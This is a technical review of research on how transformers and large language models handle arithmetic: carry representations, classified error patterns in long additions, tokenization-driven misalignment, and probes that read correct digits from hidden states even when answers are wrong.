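Researchers have found clearer carry mechanisms in small transformers trained only on arithmetic. In an early example, *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), Quirke and Barez identified parts of a small model that handle carries. Wen and colleagues cite this work as an example of the view that a model sorts the digits in each column into a few types of sum. The carry would then be a choice between separate cases rather than a continuous estimate.

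Wen and colleagues also mapped two versions of a small addition model from later work by Quirke and others. In the version with less training, threads connected the digit clusters and the errors occurred near whole values of Φ. In the fully trained version, the clusters were more isolated. A model may therefore go through a stage of noisy estimates before it learns to separate the carries cleanly, though this comparison also relies on UMAP.

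Multiplication gives a model larger carries to track. In 123 × 456 = 56088, the three products in the hundreds column add up to 3 × 4 + 2 × 5 + 1 × 6 = 28. The carry of 2 from the tens column makes 30, so the model has to write 0 and carry 3. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on a million products of four-digit numbers, with carries of up to 30, to give the answer without writing out intermediate steps. With a space between the digits, the best of three runs got 89 percent of new products right, compared with 1 percent in the single run without spaces.

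They suggest that each space gives the model a position where it can prepare the next digit. Without spaces, it has to predict each digit at the position of the previous one, so the same hidden state has to represent one digit and prepare the next. They haven't tested this against simpler explanations, such as the extra computation that additional tokens allow. The benefit also seems to depend on training with the separators. When Dalton put vertical bars between the digits of the operands, all three versions of OLMo 3 7B did worse.

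Satariyan and colleagues found a ring in the hidden states at the spaces, where a state's angle on the ring gives the incoming carry. After the fourth layer, the states for the thousands digit lay around the ring in order of their carry, from 0 to 30. By the last layer, they were grouped instead by the digit the model was about to write.

To test whether the model uses this carry, they replaced the hidden state at a single space with the state from another problem. In one test, the thousands column received a carry of 10 in the original problem and 5 in the other. Where possible, they chose pairs with the same column sum, so that only the carry differed. The thousands digit changed as expected in 46 percent of cases when they replaced the state after the third layer, 67 percent after the fourth and 84 percent after the fifth. Using the average state of many problems worked only about 10 percent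 of the time, even when they replaced the state at every layer.

Because the matched problems have the same column sum, changing the carry has the same effect as changing the column's total. The test therefore can't show whether the space holds the carry (2 in the earlier example) or the total (30). Pairs whose column sums end in different digits could distinguish the two.

The carry into the ten-thousands digit took a less direct route. Patching the space before that digit had no effect until after the fifth layer. After the third and fourth layers, patching the space before the next higher digit changed the ten-thousands digit in 36 to 39 percent of cases. Satariyan and colleagues conclude that the model first assembles the carry at this neighbouring space and then moves it to the space before the ten-thousands digit. The higher digit comes first in the text, and the model needs the same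 carry there to work out whether the ten-thousands column will produce a carry of its own.

The mistakes that remained after training were mostly in the thousands and ten-thousands digits, and almost all were off by one. A carry that is one too high or too low would produce such errors. This model also places the digits from 0 to 9 in order around a circle, so a small error in position on that circle would produce them too.

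## Which arithmetic errors does a digit code explain?

Suppose a model answers 375 + 248 with 613 instead of 623. It may have missed the carry from the units column, read the 7 in 375 as a 6, or worked out the right sum but written 1 instead of 2. Levy and Geva took errors of exactly 10 or 100 as a sign that models store numbers by digit, so it matters whether we can rule out other causes of the same errors.

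### Errors in sums of seven numbers

Levy and Geva tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals between 0 and 1000. Most of the wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 percent of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the units digit. Llama adds seven two-digit numbers correctly about half the time, and it can't have memorised these sums because there are about 10^14 ways to choose the numbers.

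They repeated the test on GPT-4o with longer sums, because it made too few mistakes on shorter ones. The paper gives the number of operands as 20 in the main text and 15 in the appendix. Most of GPT-4o's errors were also multiples of 10, and with longer numbers, multiples of 100 and 1,000 appeared too.

The error counts don't match random scatter, which would make only one in ten errors a multiple of 10, or a noisy value code, which would mostly produce errors of 1 or 2.

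The 80 percent figure is weaker evidence against a value code than it seems. An answer that is 1 too high also has only one wrong digit, unless the correct units digit is 9, so nine out of ten such errors would count as single-digit errors. The better evidence is that the wrong digit is so often the tens or hundreds digit.

### Other causes of an error of exactly 10

At least four causes could produce these errors.

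| Cause | Typical error | Where we would expect it |
|---|---|---|
| The model misreads a digit of an operand | A multiple of 1, 10 or 100 | Any column |
| The model carries one too many or too few | 10 or 100 | Next to a column whose total is close to a multiple of ten |
| The model picks an answer that shares digits with the right one | One wrong digit | Any column |
| The model gets the last digit right and the rough size wrong | 10, 20, 30 and so on | Any sum, with small errors most common |

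Carry errors never start in the units column, because no column passes a carry to it. If misreadings were equally common in every column, about a third of the errors would be in the units column. So the smaller the share of errors in the units digit, the stronger the evidence that they are carry errors. Levy and Geva write that "most" errors are multiples of 10 and 100, which could fit either explanation.

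Carries are also a plausible cause of the errors, because they are hard to compute when adding seven numbers. The carry from the units column can be anything from 0 to 6, and the noise that Wen and colleagues fitted to carries was five times as large when adding five numbers as when adding three.

Levy and Geva's example looks less like a carry error. In 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, the units add up to 23, which is well away from 20 and 30, where the carry changes. A noisy carry would seldom come out as 1 instead of 2, so a misread digit is a better explanation for the answer 823. The answer 633 is 200 too low, so a single carry would have to be off by two to cause it. This example illustrates the kind of error they found but doesn't show how common it is.

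Llama writes each of these totals as one token, but it could still choose the wrong token. It scores each candidate by comparing the final hidden state with that candidate's vector, and 823 and 833 may have similar vectors because they share two digits. Noise in the final state could then make the model choose one instead of the other, even if it had added the numbers with a value code and only the output vectors represented digits.

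Sorting the 5,000 sums by their units column would help separate these causes. If the units add up to 24 or 25, a noisy carry should rarely cause an error of 10, while misreadings should be as common as in any other sum. We could also compare the frequency of errors of 100 with that of errors of 90 and 110. If the model were roughly estimating the sum, all three would be about equally likely. If errors of 100 are clearly more common, the model usually gets the tens digit right even when the hundreds digit is wrong.

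### Comparing 121 with 171

Levy and Geva also asked Llama which of two numbers is larger, with prompts such as "between 121 or 171, the larger number is:". They used pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 that differ in one digit.

| Digit that differs | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 4,232 | 259 | 6% |
| Tens | 4,351 | 140 | 3% |
| Hundreds | 4,054 | 356 | 8% |

This task involves no carries, and the model only has to repeat a number from the prompt. Errors are therefore more likely to come from reading or comparing the numbers than from calculating or writing an answer.

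In a value code, 121 is easy to confuse with 122 and hard to confuse with 921, so nearly all errors should be in the units row. Levy and Geva conclude that closeness in value makes little difference. That seems right, but random misreadings of digits wouldn't produce the pattern in the table either, because they should cause the most errors in the units row and the fewest in the hundreds row. If the model misreads one of the 3s or 7s in 371 and 375, that mistake outweighs the difference in the units, and the model will pick the wrong number about half the time. When the hundreds digits differ, mistakes in the lower columns don't matter.

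The rates for units and tens fit this order, but the rate for hundreds doesn't. About a fifth of the hundreds pairs compare a number below 100 with a three-digit number, such as 21 with 121, and these may be harder for some other reason. The model may also favour whichever number comes first or last in the prompt. A breakdown by digit would be more informative. Because 0 and 9 are neighbours on a digit circle, Llama should confuse 101 with 191 more often than with 151.

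### Sums of up to 100 digits

In *AI-rithmetic*, a Google study from February 2026, Bie, Dick and colleagues classified the errors of larger models on much longer numbers. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they generated 100 additions of two random numbers and asked for only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, though not always steadily. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did much better, but it still made mistakes when it didn't use code or when it miscopied the result.

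Two kinds of error account for more than half of the mistakes in every model. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. In a close carry error, it carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when a column adds up to 10.

| Model | Errors explained by the two kinds | Most common shift | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | 3 places | Up to 3 |
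| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 3 places | Up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Shifts in both directions | Up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 place | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 place | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 place | 1 |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close carry errors, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Some of the remaining mistakes were runaway answers, which were at least 1.5 times as long as the correct one.

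The two kinds of error seldom overlap. Across all models, 8,081 answers met only the definition of a misalignment, 9,347 met only that of a close carry error, and 543 met both. A close carry error usually changes few digits of the answer, while a misalignment changes most of them.

### Numbers that slip by one token

The correct sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011. If the first number is shifted one place to the left, the sum becomes 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. Bie and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits match a shifted sum of this kind, with a shift of up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002 percent of the time.

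The most common shift is by the length of one token, which is three places in Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o and one place in the Gemini and Gemma models. Bie and colleagues inferred the token lengths for Claude and Gemini from the companies' token-counting tools.

GPT-5 is also more accurate when the numbers' length is a multiple of three digits. At other lengths, the last token of each number holds only one or two digits. The misalignment rates of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 rise and fall with the same three-digit period, but those of the models with single-digit tokens don't.

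The reason a short last token causes errors is less clear. Singh and Strouse found that GPT-3.5 failed when an answer was longer than its operands, because the answer's digit groups no longer lined up with those of the operands. But when two random numbers have equal length, the answer is longer about 60 percent of the time, whether or not that length is a multiple of three, so this mismatch alone can't explain the pattern. The single-digit models tended to make more misalignment errors overall, so longer tokens are not worse in themselves. Bie and colleagues suggest that only the mixture of token lengths may be harmful.

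Evidence from multiplication also suggests that models lose track of which place each digit is in. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, so that 375 would become 3x² + 7x + 5, with each digit labeled by its place. Flash did better with this prompt than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary one. The prompt also imposes a method, which may partly explain the result.

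Misalignment errors are weak evidence of how a model stores the digits of a token. A model that stored 375 as a single value could shift it by a whole token just as easily as one that stored a 3, a 7 and a 5.

### Carries at 9 and 10

To identify close carry errors, Bie and colleagues compare each answer with the correct one from left to right and stop at the first wrong digit. The error counts if that digit is 1 too high and the column to its right adds up to 9, including any carry it receives, or if the digit is 1 too low and that column adds up to 10. In 11 + 19 = 30, the units add up to 10, so an answer in the twenties is a close carry error. In 199 + 199 = 398, the tens add up to 19, so a wrong hundreds digit would not count, even though the tens digit of the correct answer is 9.

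We can calculate what share of columns are borderline. There is a 9 percent chance that two random digits add up to 8, a 10 percent chance that they add up to 9, and a 9 percent chance that they add up to 10. In a long sum, about half the columns receive a carry.

- total of 9 (9 without a carry, or 8 with one): (10% + 9%) / 2 = 9.5%
- total of 10 (10 without a carry, or 9 with one): (9% + 10%) / 2 = 9.5%

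About 19 percent of columns are therefore borderline, close to the figure of 20 percent that Bie and colleagues give.

Their model of these errors has a single parameter, p, the chance of a mistake at each borderline column. If mistakes are independent and a problem has n borderline columns, the chance of a correct answer is

(1 − p)^n

A 40-digit sum has 40 × 0.19 = 7.6 borderline columns on average. If p is 1 percent, the model gets 0.99^7.6, or about 93 percent, of such sums right. The table gives the accuracy for other values, assuming the model makes no other kind of mistake.

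| Length | Borderline columns | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 digits | 3.8 | 99.6% | 96% | 82% |
| 40 digits | 7.6 | 99.2% | 93% | 68% |
| 100 digits | 19 | 98.1% | 83% | 38% |

To test whether carry errors are independent of each other, Bie and colleagues took problems with exactly 15 borderline columns and counted how many of those columns each model got right before its first carry error. They left out problems with other kinds of error. The counts were often close to what independent errors would give, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models did better than predicted at the last borderline column.

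Carry noise explains these errors well, but so do related accounts. The one-digit lookahead that Baeumel and colleagues propose would fail only where the column's two digits add up to 9, which is the case in just over half of the borderline columns. The noisy threshold that Wen and colleagues propose could fail in any borderline column, but would fail most often where the digits further right bring the column closest to the boundary. Under the formula above, errors are equally likely in every borderline column. Breaking down Bie and colleagues' answers by type of borderline column could decide between the three accounts, but their paper doesn't do this.

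The same answers could also be used to test for digit codes. If Claude Opus 4.1 added each group of three digits as a single value, there would be no carries inside a group, so close carry errors should occur mainly at the boundaries between tokens. If they were just as common inside tokens, the model would have to be adding column by column. Hidden reasoning could invalidate the test, because a model that first writes out single digits adds by column however it stores a token.

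### Do errors grow faster than the numbers?

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* that accuracy falls faster with length than it would if every digit had the same independent chance of error. With independent errors, doubling the length would square the accuracy. The researchers tested models without tools on three repetitive tasks, including addition. Gemini 2.5 Pro added half of the pairs correctly at 344 digits, Claude Sonnet 4 at 244, Gemini 2.5 Flash at 79 and Grok 4 at 73. The data ruled out independent errors in all 19 combinations of model and task.

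Another of their tasks was to replace every letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, which involves no numbers or carries. Accuracy on this task also fell faster with length than it would if errors were independent, so the extra errors in long sums may have little to do with arithmetic.

Raju and Netrapalli reached a similar result in January 2026 and proposed a formula. They assume that small errors in attention build up with length, and that the answer goes wrong when the total crosses a threshold. The formula depends on a noise rate r, the length c and the number q of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it reduces to

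accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 / (r c²))

The next table uses r = 0.004, close to the paper's fit for DeepSeek R1's additions (r = 0.0039, q = 2.3). The last column is for independent errors, with their rate set to give the same accuracy at 10 digits.

| Length | Errors that build up | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 digits | 100% | 96% |
| 10 digits | 92% | 92% |
| 20 digits | 46% | 84% |
| 40 digits | 14% | 71% |

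The formula fits addition by DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it fits Gemini 2.5 Pro only when the prompt prescribes a method. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that without such a prompt, Pro uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. Their fit puts Flash at 50 percent accuracy at about 20 digits, while the corresponding length in Hou and colleagues' test was 79 digits. Such lengths evidently depend on the prompt as well as the model.

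This is consistent with Bie and colleagues' test, which held the number of borderline columns at 15. The test shows that carry errors don't cluster much within a problem, but p could still be higher in longer problems. Misalignments, which the test left out, could also be more common in them.

When Raju and Netrapalli asked models to add numbers of the same length in binary and in decimal, all the models did worse in binary. A base-10 code might explain this, but carry noise would also produce it, because three quarters of binary columns are borderline (their digits add up to 1 or 2), compared with 19 percent of decimal columns.

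### Multiplication and newer models

Small models make similar mistakes in multiplication. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports a manual inspection of errors from a Qwen 2.5 and a Gemma 2 model fine-tuned on four-digit multiplication. One category was a wrong carry in a column that comes to 9 or 10, as in Bie and colleagues' definition. The others were single wrong digits, either arbitrary or within 2 of the correct digit. A small error in position on a digit circle could produce the errors within 2, but so could several other faults.

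*Close enough?* (October 2026) reports that in one column of the products Qwen3.5-2B computed, a wrong digit was 12.7 times as likely to be an even distance from the right digit as an odd distance. Neither carry noise nor a slip to a neighbouring digit on the digit circle explains this pattern, because both usually produce a digit that is off by one. A model that has a separate wave of period 2 could represent that a digit is odd without representing which odd digit it is, and would then write 3 or 7 for 5 but not 4 or 6.

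The percentages from Bie and colleagues describe models from 2025 or earlier, and later models have improved quickly. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (July 2026), GPT-5.2 got 33.2 percent of four-digit multiplications right without visible reasoning, and GPT-5.5 got 98.5 percent. These scores don't show whether the remaining mistakes are of the same kinds.

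### Sorting the errors by cause

| Pattern | Cause it points to | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An operand shifted by one token | Tokenization | Thousands of answers in Bie and colleagues' test |
| A digit off by one beside a total of 9 or 10 | Carry noise | Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors in the same test |
| A wrong digit that is still correctly odd or even | A wave of period 2 | One column in *Close enough?* |
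| A right last digit and an error of some multiple of 10 | Digits, waves, carries or a rough sum | Most of Llama 3 8B's errors in sums of seven numbers |
| One digit off by two or more, the others right | Separate digits, at least in the output | Levy and Geva's example of 633 for 833, without a count |
| 0 and 9 exchanged, the other digits right | A digit circle | No published count |

So the best-documented errors can be explained without a digit code. The errors in the last row would be the most distinctive evidence for one. If the right answer is 803, a slip of one step on the tens circle, from 0 to 9, gives 893. A missed carry gives 793, a rough sum with the right last digit gives 793 or 813, and a slip in a value code gives 802 or 804. Levy and Geva have released their code, so it would be simple to extend their experiment to count errors of 90 in sums like this. A low count wouldn't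 rule out separate digits, because a model could represent each digit separately without placing 9 next to 0.

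## Does the model hold the right digits when it answers wrongly?

If a model answers 246 + 155 with 301 instead of 401, it may never have computed the 4, or it may have had the 4 in its hidden state and lost it before writing a digit. Sorting wrong answers by type doesn't show which happened. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan looked for the right digit in a model's hidden states on problems it got wrong.

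### Two digits at the equals sign

Gemma 2 2B writes one digit per token, so its hidden state at the "=" token comes just before the hundreds digit of the answer. In a test of about 320,000 additions of two three-digit numbers with sums below 1000, the model got 3,329 wrong, or about 1 percent. The hundreds digit was wrong in all but one of these wrong answers, while the units digit was wrong in only 16 percent of them.

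They picked 800 of these problems, with equal numbers for each hundreds digit from 2 to 9 and a balance of right and wrong answers. They trained one set of probes to predict the digit the model was about to write and another to predict the correct digit. They used 70 percent of the sample for training and the rest for testing.

In the last four or five layers, the circular probe, a ten-way classifier and a small neural network all predict the digit the model is about to output with about 92 percent accuracy, and the correct digit with over 90 percent. The linear probe's poor results are consistent with a circular arrangement of digits, but the sample contains no sums that begin with 0 or 1, so it can't show whether the digits form a complete circle.

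In half of the sample, the correct digit differs from the one the model writes, so a probe that could read only the model's own answer would find the correct digit about half the time. Even if the probe made no mistakes on the problems Gemma solved, an overall accuracy of 90 percent would mean it found the correct digit in 80 percent of the problems Gemma got wrong. The results were similar for a Phi-3 model, for a mixture of addition and subtraction, and for numbers of up to five digits.

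### Is the probe doing the sum?

A probe could also find the correct digit by reading the operands and adding them itself. Sun and colleagues argue that such a probe should succeed as soon as the operands are available. At layer 5, small neural networks could already read each of the six operand digits with 88 to 100 percent accuracy, but the correct answer became readable only much later. The circular probe's accuracy also supports their argument, because it did about as well as the neural network even though two weighted sums are poorly suited to working out a carry.

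The reply makes it unlikely that the probe does the whole addition, but the probe could still do the last step. By the late layers, the model may have added the hundreds digits and gathered some evidence about the carry, leaving the probe only to combine them. Sun and colleagues themselves think that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the correct answer in the hidden state, and that the model doesn't fully use this information in its output.

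The choice of problems allows an even weaker interpretation. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann found that Gemma 2 2B makes many of its mistakes when the tens digits add up to 9. Suppose it made all of them there. The tens digits add up to 9 in about one sum out of ten, so the sample would contain about 400 such problems with wrong answers but only about 40 with right ones. In 246 + 155, for example, the hundreds digits add up to 3, so the answer must begin with 3 or 4. A probe could detect that the tens digits add up to 9 and that the model is about to write 3, and output 4 for that reason alone. If it output the model's own digit for all other problems, it would be right for all 400 wrong answers and about 360 of the 400 right ones, or 95 percent of the sample, without any information about the actual carry.

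This is a calculation for an extreme case, not a published result, and the circular probe may be too simple to follow such a rule. One could test for it with only sums whose tens digits add up to 9, again with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If the probes still found the correct digit, the hidden state must contain some information about the carry that the model did not use.

### Predicting mistakes and asking again

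Sun and colleagues built five kinds of error detector from their probes. The simplest compares a probe for the model's digit with a probe for the correct digit and reports an error when their outputs differ. Another is a single neural network that directly predicts whether the answer will be right. In the late layers, most of the detectors were over 90 percent accurate and some came close to 95 percent.

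By the calculation above, a detector that only recognised difficult problems could do equally well. Wen and colleagues interpret their own detector for Qwen3-4B, which was 82 percent accurate, in much this way. They found no sharp division between right and wrong answers, so they think the detector responds to how close a hidden state is to the boundary between two digits.

The detectors also worked in word problems. Sun and colleagues took addition problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, replaced the numbers with new three-digit ones, and had Gemma write each step as an equation. Detectors trained only on bare sums were about 85 percent accurate on these steps. When Gemma explained its reasoning freely, the best detector was 72 percent accurate. Probes there could read the digit Gemma was about to write in up to 87 percent of steps, but the correct digit in only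 69 percent.

All these accuracies come from samples with many more mistakes than usual. Gemma gets only about one bare sum in a hundred wrong, so a detector with 95 percent accuracy on both right and wrong answers would raise about five false alarms for every mistake it caught.

Sun and colleagues then used a detector to decide which steps in the word problems the model should redo. It flagged 200 steps, of which 178 were wrong. After a message such as "That step looks suspicious", the model corrected at most 21 of the 178, or 11.8 percent. With four of the five messages they tried, it left unchanged all 22 flagged steps that were already right. When the message said that the step was definitely wrong, the model corrected only 9 percent and made one right answer wrong.

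If these mistakes were random, a second attempt would usually succeed, since Gemma gets 94 percent of properly formatted steps right. The low success rate suggests that the same numbers tend to produce the same mistake, or that the model copies its earlier answer. When Wen and colleagues tried this method on single digits in Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell from 86.3 to 79.9 percent. They suspect that the hidden states from the first attempt, which attention can reach, still influence the model.

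In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why models seldom notice such mistakes. They gave four small models short worked solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16" and asked whether the solutions were valid. Attention heads in the lower and middle layers compare the numbers in the solution with one another, but the models compute the sum mainly in higher layers. The check therefore happens before the model has finished computing the sum. Adding activity from higher layers to the hidden states in lower layers made the models much better at detecting errors.

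### Right answers that disappear between layers

In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik and his co-authors used their sinusoidal probes to trace whole answers through the layers of Llama 3.2 3B. The model made no mistakes in addition, so the table covers the other three operations.

| | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 99.8% | 90.4% | 5.9% |
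| Wrong answers for which some layer's probe found the correct result | 56.8% | 26.3% | 94.4% |
| Right answers for which no layer's probe found it | 0.03% | 26.1% | 5.9% |

Probing every layer gives many chances to find the correct result by chance alone, so the second row may overstate how often the model had it. In multiplication, the probes also missed the correct result in a quarter of the cases where the model answered correctly. If they don't find it when the model answers wrongly, that is therefore weak evidence that the model never had it.

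To find where the model lost correct results, Štefánik and his co-authors counted how often a probe found the result after one layer but not after the next. In division, layer 5 lost it in more than 10 percent of all cases. For multiplication and for division, they then removed the three layers they most suspected, one at a time. Without layer 4, accuracy in multiplication rose from 90.4 to 92.9 percent, but removing either of the other two layers didn't help. In division, each of the three removals reduced the number of errors, by 27 to 64 percent.

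Those reductions imply that removing a single layer raised division accuracy from 6 percent to between 31 and 66 percent. It seems unlikely that one layer was ruining so many calculations. The layer may instead have led the model to answer in a different form, such as a decimal where the test expected a whole number. Sorting the wrong answers by form would show whether this happened. Štefánik and his co-authors also warn that the probes find very few correct results in the lower layers, which limits how widely the method applies.

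The researchers had more success with another intervention in the upper layers. When the model was about to give a wrong answer, they mixed its hidden state with a vector that their probe reads as the correct answer. Across three models, this fixed up to 30 percent of multiplication errors and 42 percent of division errors. The test shows that later layers can sometimes turn the pattern that the probe reads into the right token, but not that the model already had the answer, because the researchers supplied it.

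### Checking the column sum against the carry

Wen and colleagues looked for the parts from which a model could work out the correct digit. They again had Qwen3-4B add three 10-digit numbers, and trained one probe to read the last digit of the column sum and another to estimate Φ, the continuous quantity whose whole part is the carry. They used the two readings to check each digit that the model was about to write:

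1. List the plausible carries, which are the whole parts of all values within a tolerance δ of the estimated Φ.
2. Keep the model's digit if adding one of these carries to the column sum gives that digit.
3. Otherwise, replace it with the last digit of the column sum plus the whole part of the estimate.

In 123 + 392 + 136 = 651, the hundreds digits add up to 5 and Φ is 1.51. Suppose the probes read both correctly but the model is about to write 7. With δ = 0.1, the values from 1.41 to 1.61 allow only a carry of 1, so the method replaces the 7 with a 6. If the estimate were 1.95, the range would extend beyond 2 and also allow a carry of 2, so the method would keep the 7.

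With this tolerance, the method corrected 30.5 percent of the wrong digits and kept 98.1 percent of the right ones, which raised accuracy from 86.3 to 89.6 percent. With no tolerance, it corrected 44.4 percent of the wrong digits but made 5.9 percent of the right ones wrong. The next table shows the share of sums with every digit right. The last column is for a simpler method, which always writes the digit that a probe for the correct digit predicts.

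| Model | Unaided | Check with δ = 0.1 | Probe for the correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 10 digits | 28.1% | 32.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, 10 digits | 31.7% | 35.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, 12 digits | 56.3% | 57.1% | 64.4% |

The simpler method did better in two of the three models, so the improvement doesn't depend on checking the column sum against the carry. Wen and colleagues argue that their check is still informative because it uses the model's internal consistency, while the simpler method relies on outside supervision. But they also needed correct column sums and carries to train the probes for their check.

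To find out which reading caused the remaining mistakes, they replaced each one with its true value in turn, with no tolerance.

| Replaced with its true value | Accuracy on all digits | On digits the model got wrong | On digits the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 86.7% | 42.3% | 93.9% |
| Carry | 96.0% | 69.3% | 99.0% |
| Column sum | 90.5% | 65.4% | 94.6% |

Knowing the true carry helps more overall, and Wen and colleagues conclude that the noisy carry is the main bottleneck. But the gap between the two probes is smaller on the digits that the model got wrong. With no tolerance, the method always writes the column sum plus the carry, so with the correct carry, the digit is right exactly when the column-sum probe is. The column-sum probe was therefore right for 69 percent of the digits that the model got wrong, and the carry probe for 65 percent. Most of the carry probe's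 disadvantage comes from digits that the model got right.

A separate test on the fifth digit of the answer gives stronger evidence that the model holds the right column sum. On a sample with equal numbers of right and wrong digits, a probe identified the full column sum, from 0 to 27, with 89 percent accuracy, so it must have been right for at least 79 percent of the digits the model got wrong. Of the model's 705 mistakes on this digit, 93 percent were off by one, as we would expect if it usually had the right column sum and the wrong carry.

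### Reading, combining or writing?

In short sums, misread operands are unlikely to be the main cause of wrong answers. Half the answers in Sun and colleagues' sample were wrong, but their probes misread few operand digits. Even if every misreading belonged to a different wrong answer, misreadings would account for fewer than half of the mistakes. In very long sums, however, the models Bie and colleagues tested often lined up the operands incorrectly.

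The evidence suggests that errors in addition come mainly from the step that combines the columns. A probe can usually read the correct column sum from the hidden states even when the answer is wrong, and most wrong digits are off by one. A minority of errors may start in the column sum itself, unless the probe is less reliable on those hidden states.

There is less evidence that models finish an addition correctly and then lose the answer while writing it. In Qwen3-4B, this could happen between layer 24, where probes can first read the answer digit, and about layer 30, where applying the model's own output step to the hidden state first reveals it. If the mistake occurred in this interval, probes should find the correct digit first and the wrong one later. In Gemma, however, the correct digit and the digit the model is about to write become readable over much the same layers. These results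 are averages over many problems, so following individual wrong sums from layer to layer would be a better test. Llama's wrong divisions are the best candidates for answers lost on the way to the output, since the correct result was readable at some layer in nearly all of them.
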